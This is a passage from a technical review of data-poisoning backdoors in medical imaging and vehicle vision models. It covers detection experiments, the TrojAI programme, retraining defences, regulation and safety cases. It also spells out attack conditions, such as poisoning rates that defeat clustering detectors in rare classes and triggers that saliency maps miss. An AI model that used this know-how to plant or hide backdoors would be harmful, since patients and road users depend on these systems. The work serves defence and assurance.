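The medical test used 4,708 chest X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels, with and without pneumonia. The other test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten equal classes. Tamang added a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to some images and gave them the target class's label. Tamang then trained a small network from five random starting points at each poisoning rate and on clean data, for a total of 40 networks.

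The table gives averages over the five networks. ASR is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the network assigned to the target class. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned training image scores higher than a random clean one.

| Images | Poisoning rate | ASR | Spectral signatures, AUROC | Share of poisoned images that clustering flagged | Combined score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
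| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, clustering alone found nearly every poisoned image, and Tamang doesn't claim that the combination improves on it. The spectral method looks weaker, but most of its shortfall comes from the use of ranks. The highest-scoring image in a clean class gets the same rank as the highest-scoring image in the poisoned class, so even a perfect ordering can't reach an AUROC of 1. At 5% poisoning, the target class held 1,214 clean and 235 poisoned X-rays, and the other class held 3,259 clean ones. If the poisoned images filled the top of their class, their average rank would be 0.919,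 and the AUROC would be

(1,214 × 1 + 3,259 × 0.919) / 4,473 ≈ 0.941

The measured value was 0.940. The same calculation gives 0.986 at 1% and 0.900 at 10%, which are also close to the measurements. The spectral method therefore ordered the examples in the poisoned class almost perfectly, and the only thing missing was a way to identify which class was poisoned.

Tamang also tried a stricter rule that flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. In the one run with published details, clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned X-rays and the stricter rule caught 145, both without false alarms. The stricter rule missed the other 90 because it could flag at most a tenth of the class, which was 145 images.

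### Why both methods failed at 10%

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time and the combined detector did little better than chance. The likely reason is the share of the target class that was poisoned. If a class makes up a share q of the original data, and the attacker adds poisoned images equal to a share p of the whole collection, the poisoned share of that class becomes

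p / (p + q)

In CIFAR-10, q is 0.1, so 10% poisoning makes the poisoned share of the target class 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. This is above the 0.35 limit, and clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. At 5% poisoning the share was 0.33, just under the limit. In the X-rays the target class was larger, about 26% of the collection, so even 10% poisoning raised the share to only 0.28. Tamang treats the limit as a plausible but unconfirmed explanation, because nobody examined the two groups that k-means had formed before the limit suppressed them.

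The limit matters most for rare classes. Rearranging the formula shows that the poisoned share exceeds 0.35 once p is greater than about 0.54q. For a disease that makes up 2% of a collection, a poisoning rate of 1.1% is enough. Raising the limit to 0.5 would help only until half the class is poisoned, because neither group is then the smaller one.

The limit can't explain why the spectral method failed too, since that method doesn't use it, and Tamang offers no explanation. The scoring formula suggests one. Suppose the centres of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance D apart, and the poisoned share of the class is ε. The class average then lies εD from the clean centre and (1 − ε)D from the poisoned centre. The ratio of the two groups' typical scores is

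((1 − ε) / ε)²

When 1% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, poisoned images make up about 9% of the target class (ε = 0.09), and their calculated squared distance from the class average is 100 times that of the clean images. This ratio falls to 4 at 5% poisoning and to 1 at 10%, where the score can't separate the two groups because they are equally far from the average. The measured AUROC also fell as poisoning increased. The calculation ignores the spread within each group, so it needs checking against the activations.

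A developer could have caught this attack by counting the images in each class. The attack doubled the target class from 5,000 images to 10,000, which would be obvious in a dataset that was supposed to have equal classes. The expected number of cases is less certain in a clinical collection, but a sudden doubling of one diagnosis should still prompt questions.

Tamang could not explain why false alarms varied. Clustering flagged no clean X-rays in the five runs without poisoning. On clean CIFAR-10, it flagged nothing in three runs, but 1,731 images (3.5%) in one and 1,499 (3.0%) in another. Perhaps k-means sometimes finds a natural subgroup, such as one type of truck. Full-size radiographs have many natural subgroups, including patients with drains and images from different scanners, so a hospital shouldn't expect zero false alarms just because the tiny X-rays produced none.

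The test was also easy in other respects. The trigger was a solid square in a fixed place, and the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection. The study did not include a less conspicuous trigger, such as Feng and colleagues' frequency pattern. At 10% poisoning, one of the five X-ray networks was only 46.8% accurate on clean images, so a developer would have rejected it without any backdoor detector.

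### Inspecting a finished model

TrojAI, the US research programme that Reese and colleagues describe in their 2026 final report, concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from outside and never receive the training data. Searching that data for poison was largely outside its scope. The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and ran research teams' detection software on models that the teams could not see.

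Several early rounds used invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The triggers included coloured polygons and colour filters that changed the whole picture. Some worked only on one class of sign or in one position. Later rounds covered object detectors, language models and other software. In the object detectors, the trigger could delete the box around an object.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights and needs no images. It is quick, but works best on small models and when the defender has similar models for comparison, some clean and some backdoored. Trigger inversion starts with some clean images and, for each class, searches for a small change that makes the model assign them all to that class. If a tiny patch is enough for one class while others need a much larger change, the patch may be a planted trigger.

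Reese's team considers trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach. Its best results had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four image-classification rounds, 0.86 in a later one, and 0.93 and 0.96 in two object-detection rounds. These scores measure how well the software ranked whole models, not single images. Results depended heavily on the software used, and another team's trigger inversion scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the same rounds.

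A buyer would see many more false alarms than these scores suggest. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 might catch 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 15% of clean ones. In a test where half the models have backdoors, 85% of its warnings would be correct. If only one model in 1,000 on the market had a backdoor, about one warning in 180 would be correct.

Some false alarms point to real faults. Clean models can learn shortcuts that an attacker could exploit like a trigger, which Reese's team calls "natural trojans". Ordinary misclassification also caused false alarms. A warning can therefore justify testing a model further, but it isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

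Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were built for. One team's software did well on the third image-classification round but poorly on the second and fourth. Many detectors were sensitive to the type of trigger and to training settings, such as how long the model had trained. Trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, so it can perform poorly when the trigger is a filter that changes the whole image or a pattern that resembles normal content. It also requires a lot of computation.

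An attacker may accept a backdoor that works only some of the time. The testers compared how well detectors found weaker and stronger backdoors in two rounds, both on language models. In one round, AUROC was typically less than 0.05 lower for the weaker backdoors. In the other, detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors varied widely on weak ones, and the worst did no better than guessing, though this comparison used only 12 weakly backdoored models.

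### Retraining on trusted data

A developer who has some trusted images can skip the search and retrain the model on them. Truong and colleagues tested this by training each of three standard networks on a poisoned dataset, then training it further on clean images from the same original collection, with one clean image for every four in the poisoned set.

On the flower photographs, with a black square as the trigger, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 8% for ResNet-50, from 65% to 18% for NasNet and from 33% to 5% for NasNet-Mobile. Accuracy on clean images changed by no more than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with a wave pattern as the trigger, retraining reduced the attack success rate for ResNet-50 from 90% to 6%.

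Some of the remaining misclassifications are ordinary errors. A five-class network with 88% accuracy on clean images misclassifies 12% of them. If those errors were spread evenly, about 3% of the images from other classes would land in the target class even without a backdoor. The 5% and 8% are not far above that, but NasNet's 18% is well above it. Retraining was also less reliable against strong patterns that covered the whole image, although a person could easily spot most of those.

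Nobody can guarantee the same result for every model. In the simple classifier with a spare pixel, clean images never change the weight that carries the backdoor, so retraining would leave it in place. In a deep network, the trigger shares weights with genuine features, so retraining also disturbs the backdoor. The effect depends on the network and on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor survived retraining, but their attacker controlled the original training. Truong's attacker could change only the data.

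That many trusted images may be hard to get. At the same ratio, a developer who trained a model on the 112,120 radiographs in ChestX-ray14 would need about 28,000 more with reliable labels. Truong and colleagues did not test how small the trusted set could be. They also used images of flowers and everyday objects, so their figures shouldn't be applied directly to road signs or scans.

The researchers also tried to weaken the backdoor during initial training by penalizing how a network arranges images internally. The most effective penalty cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 82% to 51% across 50 networks, but slightly reduced accuracy. Another technique, which blends the internal representations of pairs of images, did not reduce the ASR.

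TrojAI's teams developed other ways to repair a model. One, selective amnesia, first retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both its normal skill and the backdoor. It then relearns the normal task from a small set of correctly labelled images. The programme scored repairs of backdoored models by

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

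so a repair that halves the ASR and keeps all the accuracy scores 0.5. A repair can't raise a false alarm, but it can reduce the accuracy of a model that had no backdoor. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a low ASR for the known trigger doesn't rule out others.

### Checking images as they arrive

When a model might contain a backdoor, software can still check each image before or while the model processes it. One TrojAI team used 288 sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, to train a second network to recognise suspicious activations. For each new image, this network compares the classifier's activations with those for 300 reference images. It can reject the image or correct the activations so that the classifier gives the right answer.

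| Defence | Triggered images that still worked | Clean accuracy of backdoored models | Clean accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing some of the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Correction clearly did best, but it depended on a large collection of sign classifiers with known backdoors. A hospital would have nothing comparable for chest X-rays. The choice of reference images mattered too. In a separate test, 18% of attacks got through when the reference images came from the same kind of data, and 29% when they came from elsewhere.

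Rejecting an image has different consequences in a clinic than in a car. If a department ran 1,000 scans a day through a filter that wrongly rejected 7% of them, radiologists would have to read 70 scans without the software's help, which is inconvenient but safe. In a moving car, no one can review a rejected image of a stop sign in time. The software would have to slow the car, use the map or wait for a clearer view, and an attacker could trigger rejections to disrupt traffic.

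A person can also look at a saliency map, although Nwadike and colleagues' one example, a black square on a radiograph, gives little evidence about other triggers. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, compared three kinds of map on brain MRI slices and skin photographs. The triggers in the brain scans were a tiny change to the brightness of the black background and a slight distortion of the whole picture, while those in the skin photographs were doctors' real pen marks.

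All three backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered test images. The background trigger worked every time, on three network designs, and only the simplest type of map exposed it. That type measures how much the model's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The second type multiplies that sensitivity by the pixel's value, which probably explains why it missed the trigger, since the altered pixels were almost black and their values were near zero. The third type, Guided Grad-CAM, also highlighted the wrong regions. A hospital that relied on either of the last two types could have judged a backdoored model safe.

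The simplest map also highlighted parts of the background in a scan that had a real tumour and no trigger. If that happened regularly, a hospital could find the backdoor before anyone used it. But networks sometimes respond to backgrounds for harmless reasons, so the map needs to be compared with one from a clean model, which Nikulins and colleagues don't show.

For 25 images per trigger, the team removed pixels in order of their estimated importance, 250 at a time, and measured how the model's confidence changed. Results for the distortion were erratic, perhaps because the trigger and the anatomy occupy the same pixels. For the pen marks, all three maps highlighted the ink. The pixel-removal test is less informative for this trigger because the team replaced the removed pixels with white, and the model labelled an entirely white image malignant with 100% confidence. The study gives no false-alarm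 rate for any of the maps.

### Disrupting the pattern during training

Developers routinely vary their training images by flipping, cropping or recolouring them, a practice called augmentation. If the changes break up an attacker's pattern, the network may never learn it. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong, 2025) tested this on German and Chinese signs. The attack added faint noise to every training image, using one pattern for each class, and left the labels correct. The network learned the noise instead of the signs and then failed on ordinary photographs.

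The strongest noise cut accuracy on German signs from 99.90% to 10.6%. Training on greyscale, recoloured and inverted copies restored it to 96.05%. On Chinese signs, the attack cut accuracy from 98.56% to 25.18%, and the same training restored it to 98.08%. Adversarial training, which exposes the network to deliberately misleading noise, did slightly worse, with accuracy of 91.52% on German signs and 96.04% on Chinese signs.

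This attack has no trigger and makes the whole model worse, so the results don't measure protection against a backdoor. The attack also fails easily, as accuracy was above 90% without any defence when only 95% of the German training images were poisoned. The defence needs clean images, because the developer keeps adding transformations until accuracy on a clean set is high enough. Hapuarachchi's team had 7,842 clean German signs for that purpose, a fifth of all the images. Adding them to the training set would probably have defeated the attack. A model with a backdoor is accurate on clean images from the start, so the developer couldn't use this check to see that more transformations were needed.

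Whether a transformation helps depends on the trigger. Converting images to greyscale might weaken a backdoor that depends on the colour of a laser spot, but it would leave a white square unchanged. It would also make red and green lights harder to tell apart, so a developer could not use it freely for traffic lights. Random flips and crops greatly weakened one attack in Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, but the road-sign experiments did not use that attack.

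The colour changes don't apply to lidar scans. A developer could instead drop random points or vary the reflection strengths during training. Either might disrupt a trigger like Chaturvedi and colleagues' reflective decal, though too much of either could also hide small or distant objects. The sign results don't show whether the benefit would outweigh that risk.

Hapuarachchi and colleagues also trained a small network to separate poisoned signs from clean ones. It classified 99.1% to 99.97% of test images correctly, depending on the strength of the noise. Half of its training and test images were poisoned in the same way, which favors the detector. They don't report false alarms separately, but a 0.9% error rate on 39,209 clean signs would produce about 350 false alarms. If 0.1% of a collection that size were poisoned, it would contain only 39 poisoned images.

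### Correct labels, ordinary objects and flipped labels

Most of the backdoors in these tests combined an added pattern with a wrong label. When the label is correct, the methods that search training data have less to find. In *Bait and Switch*, the pictures of green lights beside a dog billboard were correctly labeled. The billboard might make their activations differ from those of other green lights, but so might the weather or the junction. Tamang did not test such a case, and Truong and colleagues left clean-label attacks for later work. Hapuarachchi's noise is a clean-label attack, but it has no trigger.

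Trusted data can also fail to remove a backdoor triggered by a real object if the data include no pictures of that object. Adding correctly labelled pictures of the object should help, if the developer knows which object to include. For billboards, that would mean pictures of each advertisement beside red, yellow and green lights, so that the advertisement no longer predicts the colour.

The pen-mark experiment comes closest to testing an ordinary object as a trigger. Nikulins and colleagues collected 335 photographs with pen marks, 294 of them of benign lesions, and labelled them all malignant without changing any pixels. The 294 mislabelled photographs made up 4.4% of the 6,700 images, and the resulting model called 96% of the marked test images malignant. Saliency maps showed that the model relied on ink, but they would look much the same if doctors had marked suspicious lesions more often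 than others. A developer can measure the problem directly by comparing the model's results on marked and unmarked lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

Flipped labels without a trigger are even harder for most of these methods to handle. Trigger inversion has nothing to reconstruct, and a saliency map may highlight the same lesion that a radiologist would examine. Clustering might separate mislabelled melanomas from real moles, but a class of benign lesions already contains many different types. Retraining on correct labels should work in principle if the trusted set includes enough patients from the affected group. Pathology records and a log of who changed each label are likely to be more useful here than any search of the model's activations.

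## Assurance practice for vehicles and medical devices

A developer can check labels against pathology records or a log of changes only if somebody has kept them. Safety and security rules influence what manufacturers keep and test, but they were written mainly to deal with faulty parts, hacked computers and difficult road conditions, and few mention training data. Statutes and regulations bind manufacturers, but most standards and regulators' guidance are only recommendations, and drafts may still change.

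### Four documents for vehicles

UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity. The European Union has required it for all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it. Where the regulation applies, an approval authority must certify a carmaker's system for managing cybersecurity and approve each vehicle type before the carmaker can sell it. The carmaker has to identify the risks, reduce them, test whether its measures work, and monitor for attacks after sale.

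An annex lists threats that the carmaker must consider, most of them involving the car's communications, its software updates and the company's servers. The list doesn't mention poisoned training data, but it does include employees abusing their access to the servers, and a carmaker could reasonably treat a tampered dataset as an example of that threat. However, the required tests check the measures that the carmaker chose, so if the carmaker never considered poisoning, there would be no measure against it to test.

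Many carmakers meet the regulation by following ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021. Engineers list what an attacker might target, describe how an attack could happen, and rate its damage and feasibility. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Under the standard, carmakers and suppliers also agree on who does which security work, which matters when a contractor labels the images. Engineers often rate feasibility by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor would rate as difficult because the attacker has to control the original training. The billboards in *Bait and Switch* need far less skill, but the attacker has to know when and where the recording cars will drive. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology or a poisoning test for either attack.

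ISO 21448, another voluntary standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers search for conditions in a scene that lead to dangerous behaviour. An advertisement that happens to appear mostly beside green lights in the training data would be such a condition. If an attacker put it there deliberately, the standard would not cover it, because it excludes cybersecurity threats. The network learns the same shortcut either way and the same test would expose it, so it makes little sense for a company to skip the test because its safety team considers poisoning the security team's responsibility.

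The newest of the four is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It is a voluntary specification that extends ISO 21448, and the ISO 26262 series on malfunctions, to AI. According to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Carmakers instead build an assurance argument for each project. The specification has clauses on datasets, training tools, data collected from cars in use, and retraining. Its safety analysis focuses on ways a system falls short of its task, and none of its clause headings mentions poisoning or deliberate attacks.

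None of the four appears to require a specific test for poisoned data. A carmaker could choose to include one in the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 or the dataset analysis of ISO/PAS 8800.

### Controls over a driving dataset

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), written by a five-person team at the chip company Qualcomm, explains how to apply the dataset part of ISO/PAS 8800. It describes a life cycle that runs from requirements and design through collection, labelling and checking to maintenance. It leaves protection against unauthorised changes to future research, so readers can only infer how well its controls would work against poisoning. The billboard attack is a good test case because all its labels are correct.

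When planning data collection, developers specify the countries, weather, lighting and road types they need. They can also set a minimum number of different traffic lights, which is more useful against poisoning than a minimum number of frames because many frames can show the same light. In *Bait and Switch*, 37,200 frames came from only 37 lights. The paper also recommends storing each scene's location, conditions and sensor calibration. Adding the name of whoever labelled or changed the scene would make this a provenance record, which shows where each training example came from and who has handled it.

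With that record, a developer could look for the billboards directly. An ordinary advertisement beside a traffic light appears with every colour, because the light keeps changing. Suppose a light is green 40% of the time and recording cars pass it on 20 separate occasions. The chance that an advertisement which is always there appears only with green is

0.4²⁰ ≈ 0.00000001

or about one in 90 million. An electronic billboard that changes with the light would therefore stand out after a few visits, as long as the developer counts visits instead of neighbouring frames and has software that recognises the objects around the light.

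Much of the labelling in large driving datasets is automatic. Abbaspour and colleagues describe using models to propose labels and other software to look for errors, because human review is slow. A poisoned labelling model can repeat the same error across the whole dataset. A checking model trained on separate data could catch that error, but one trained on the same data might have learned it too. Neither would flag a green light with a trigger beside it, such as a picture of a dog, if the light were labelled correctly.

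Curation includes choosing which scenes to keep and dividing them into training and test sets. Driving datasets often contain repeated recordings of the same streets, which inflates test scores, so the team discusses placing training and test scenes in different areas. The team also describes perceptual hashing, which helps find near-duplicates by giving similar images similar short codes. Using separate areas would keep the attacker's billboards out of the test set. The backdoor could then no longer raise the model's score, but the test still wouldn't reveal it.

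Some of the framework's checks only measure quantity. One sample requirement is at least 10,000 annotated images, which a dataset could meet even if 500 of its images were poisoned. Another method, error guessing, is better suited to finding backdoors. Engineers think of a likely mistake, such as treating a shadow as an obstacle, and build or collect scenes that would provoke it. They could do the same with possible backdoor triggers, such as billboards, traffic cones and stickers.

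Maintenance includes watching for changes between old and new data. One measure the team mentions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where Q(x) is the share of scenes of type x in the old data and P(x) is their share in the new data. It responds weakly to rare objects. If scenes with a certain billboard doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, D would be about 0.0004. If night scenes rose from 30% to 35%, as they might in autumn, D would be about 0.0058, or 15 times as much. An alarm set high enough to ignore the seasons would miss the billboard.

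The framework also has a feedback loop in which developers relabel scenes that the deployed model got wrong and retrain on them. This improves the model but could also help an attacker. If the system prioritises confusing scenes, someone who stages one is more likely to get it into the next training set. Developers could limit that by capping how many new scenes come from any one junction.

### Medical devices in the United States

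Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the main binding security rule for US medical devices. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must plan how to handle vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply a list of the device's software components. The section doesn't explicitly require the list to include training datasets.

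The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains what evidence it wants in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026. The guidance covers threat modelling, components from other companies and security testing, but none of its headings concerns training data. FDA lists it as final, but it isn't binding, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

The February version changed little. FDA issued it as a Level 2 guidance, which DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes as covering minor policy changes and technical clarifications. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the February version replaced references to the old quality regulation with references to the new one. The new regulation is binding and took effect on 2 February 2026. It requires manufacturers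 to manage risk throughout their quality system, but it is up to them to recognise poisoning as one of the risks.

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is much more specific. It names data poisoning as a threat to medical diagnosis and warns that attackers could embed backdoors during training. The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. FDA had put it on a list of lower-priority work a year earlier, but in April 2026 MedTech Dive reported that the agency's device centre planned to finalise it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that this had become a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

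To counter poisoning, the FDA suggests data validation and authentication, anomaly detection, adversarial training, and integrity checks such as cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single pixel changes the code. If a hospital records the hash when it exports a scan, the developer can detect any later edit. Hashing doesn't help if the trigger was already in the scan at export, and it doesn't protect the diagnostic label unless the hospital hashes that too.

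For forged data that introduces bias, FDA's suggestions include differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one patient's record can affect the model. In its basic form it guarantees that

P(outcome with k altered records) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome without them)

where ε is a number that the developer chooses, and a smaller ε means stronger protection but usually a less accurate model. With ε at 0.1, an attacker who alters 10 records can make a given outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With 100 records the limit is about 22,000 times, which is no useful protection. The method therefore suits an attacker who controls a handful of records, fewer than most of the experiments on medical images used.

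Another suggestion, secure multi-party computation, lets hospitals train a model together without showing each other their data. This prevents them from checking each other's images for poisoning, so the method needs an additional check.

The draft's minimum security tests, fuzz testing and penetration testing, are also a poor match for the threat it describes. Fuzz testing feeds software malformed inputs to see how it responds, but a scan with a trigger is a valid input. Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, might show that an outsider could reach the training archive, but not whether someone already had.

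### Annotators, test sets and small groups

The draft's advice on data management may protect against poisoning better than its security section does. FDA wants manufacturers to identify the clinical sites that supplied data, control dataset versions, describe the annotators' expertise and plan how to handle wrong annotations. It also recommends that annotators assess images without knowing each other's decisions. Suppose a developer assigns two of 40 annotators at random to each image, and two of the 40 are colluding. They will be paired on only about one image in 780. An honest annotator will also label every other image that either of them handles, so a pattern of disagreements could reveal who is flipping labels.

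FDA's draft guidance also wants test data kept away from the developers, and says the data should generally come from different clinical sites than the training data. This makes it much harder for one person to poison both the training and test data. The draft warns that a model can learn from a ruler in melanoma photographs instead of the lesion, and that the error is hard to notice if the test photographs contain the same clue. A planted trigger can also go unnoticed if the test data are poisoned in the same way.

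The advice is weaker on small groups of patients. Manufacturers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, but a group needs enough patients for statistical proof only if they make a specific claim about it. Suppose a test set contains 10 cancers from one age group, and flipped labels have cut the model's sensitivity for that group from 90% to 60%. The model would still have about a one-in-six chance of finding at least 8 of the 10, and a reviewer would then have little reason to object.

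Most AI imaging software reaches the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA generally doesn't require a plan for monitoring these devices' performance after sale, though it may for riskier or novel ones. Manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a poisoned model that misses a few extra cancers may never produce a recognisable malfunction.

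Health organisations have added their own advice, including the November 2025 coalition guidance, which lists model poisoning as a threat. CR515:2025, a consensus report from the medical technology standards body AAMI, is also advisory.

### Retraining without a new review

A manufacturer that wants to retrain a diagnostic model can ask FDA to approve the plan in advance. The agency issued its first guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and the final version in August 2025, according to National Law Review. Maynard Nexsen's *The AI in SaMD Trifecta* explains that FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without applying again each time. The guidance is a recommendation, but a change outside the authorised plan may need a new application.

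A plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If someone poisons the new training data, those tests may be the last check before the model affects patients. If the plan requires only a minimum AUROC, a model trained on randomly flipped labels could pass.

Comparing the old and new models case by case would be a stronger test. In the earlier example of an age group with 2% of the cancers, the comparison would show that the poisoned model missed 18 cancers that the old model had found, all in that group, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In practice, retraining also changes some results at random, so the pattern would be less clear. The method needs trusted labels and an old model that isn't poisoned.

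### The EU's AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components. The article doesn't specify which measures or tests to use. It is unclear how far the general duty to resist outsiders covers a labelling contractor, who has permission to use the data. The part on training data doesn't mention permission, and the safer reading for a developer is that it includes insiders.

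The Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment under EU device law, as diagnostic imaging software normally does. Article 15 then applies directly, as do rules that require developers to consider and document where their data came from and to document how it was labelled. Cars are on a separate list, and most of the Act doesn't apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The maker of a traffic-light classifier therefore has no direct duty under Article 15(5).

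According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. EU device law already requires manufacturers to take information security into account when they develop software, though it doesn't mention poisoning. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to the same list as cars. If that became law, the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

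| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it means for poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in countries that apply it | General duty to find and reduce risks; poisoning not listed |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Engineers can include poisoning in the threat analysis |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Covers accidental shortcuts, excludes deliberate attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Dataset safety analysis; no clause heading on poisoning |
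| Section 524B | Binding in the US | General security duties for connected devices |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, recommended | No heading on training data |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Names poisoning and backdoors, suggests controls |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Final, recommended | Protection depends on the tests in each plan |
| November 2025 health-sector guidance | Recommended | Lists model poisoning as a threat |
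| AAMI CR515:2025 | Recommended | Advisory only |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | In law; applies to medical devices from August 2028, not directly to cars | Requires measures against poisoning where appropriate |

### A safety case for a traffic-light classifier

Since no rule prescribes a test, a manufacturer must itself argue that its precautions are enough. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a traffic-light classifier, the manufacturer could claim that no object a passer-by might place near a light will make the car enter a junction on red in more than 1% of approaches.

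Provenance records support the claim by showing which junctions and vehicles the images came from and who annotated them. Comparing the objects in the images with the traffic-light colours shows whether anyone has linked the two. Double annotation helps rule out wrong labels. Searching the finished model for planted triggers adds some support, but a clean result is weak evidence because such searches can miss a backdoor.

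The strongest evidence would come from driving past the objects. The developer could put billboards, stickers and cones beside lights in a trusted set of test streets, in a simulator and on a closed road, and let the classifier control the car. If the true failure rate with some object were 1%, the chance of 300 independent approaches without a failure would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

So 300 clean approaches would support the 1% limit with about 95% confidence, for that object in those conditions. Twenty objects would take 6,000 approaches, which is practical in a simulator but slow on a test track. The developer would also need to show that the simulator's results match those on the road.

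An independent check on the traffic light's colour would cover some of the cases that nobody tests. A second classifier, trained on images from another supplier, could examine only a small area around the lamps. If a billboard fooled the first classifier in 20% of approaches and the second in 5%, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1%. Two classifiers trained on the same streets might fail together far more often. The car should treat a disagreement as a red light, which is safe for crossing traffic but would let an attacker hold up cars by causing disagreements.

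Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer can log disagreements and look for junctions where they cluster. It can also keep earlier versions of the model ready to restore. Restoring an earlier version helps only if it was trained before the poisoning, so the manufacturer needs to store the exact dataset version with each model.

The main gap is that the tests do not cover triggers nobody thought of. Testing 20 objects gives no statistical confidence about a twenty-first. The developer also assumes that the two classifiers are independent, but can test this only with the triggers it knows. The evidence therefore does not support a claim about all objects. A sound safety case would limit the claim to the tested objects and rely on the second classifier, the map and cautious driving for the rest.

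### A safety case for a lesion detector

The manufacturer of a lesion detector could claim that the model finds at least 85% of biopsy-confirmed cancers in every patient group for which it is sold. A claim about each group matters because flipped labels in a small group barely change the overall detection rate.

The provenance record should link each training image to its hospital, scanner, annotators and pathology report, using a code that protects the patient's identity. This makes it possible to check "benign" labels against biopsies. Two annotators should label each image independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

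The main evidence is a trusted test set from other hospitals, with labels confirmed by biopsy. People who can't alter the training data should manage this test set. If the model found 90 of 100 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 83% to 94%, so 100 cancers would be too few to rule out a true sensitivity below 85%. If it found 180 of 200, the interval would start just above 85%.

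Two hundred cancers per group is a demanding target. If a group accounts for 2% of cancers, an ordinary sample would need about 10,000 cancers to include 200 from that group. The manufacturer would have to seek out such patients or state that it hasn't shown that the model works for them. The second option is cheaper, and the hospital would at least know to be careful with those patients.

The manufacturer should also test whether the model relies on clues outside the lesion. It can compare the model's results on the same lesions with and without pen marks, rulers and other common objects, and search the model for planted patterns. Saliency maps may help, but they can miss a working trigger.

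A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the software's result serves the same purpose as the car's second classifier. The FDA already treats studies that compare readers with and without the software as the usual main evidence for diagnostic imaging aids. Those studies use ordinary cases, so a manufacturer would need to add some in which the software's result is deliberately wrong.

After sale, the hospital can compare the software's results with later biopsies and restore an earlier model if one group's results get worse. However, missed cancers come to light slowly. Running a fixed set of confirmed cases through the software after every update would detect a new loss of sensitivity within hours, but only in groups that the set represents.

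Even with this evidence, a backdoor could go undetected. The manufacturer can test only the groups it has defined, and an attacker might target a combination it hasn't tested, such as older women scanned on one brand of machine. A backdoor could also respond to a pattern that no test image contains. Restricting who can alter scans in the archive makes such a backdoor harder to exploit but doesn't remove it.

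### What manufacturers do in practice

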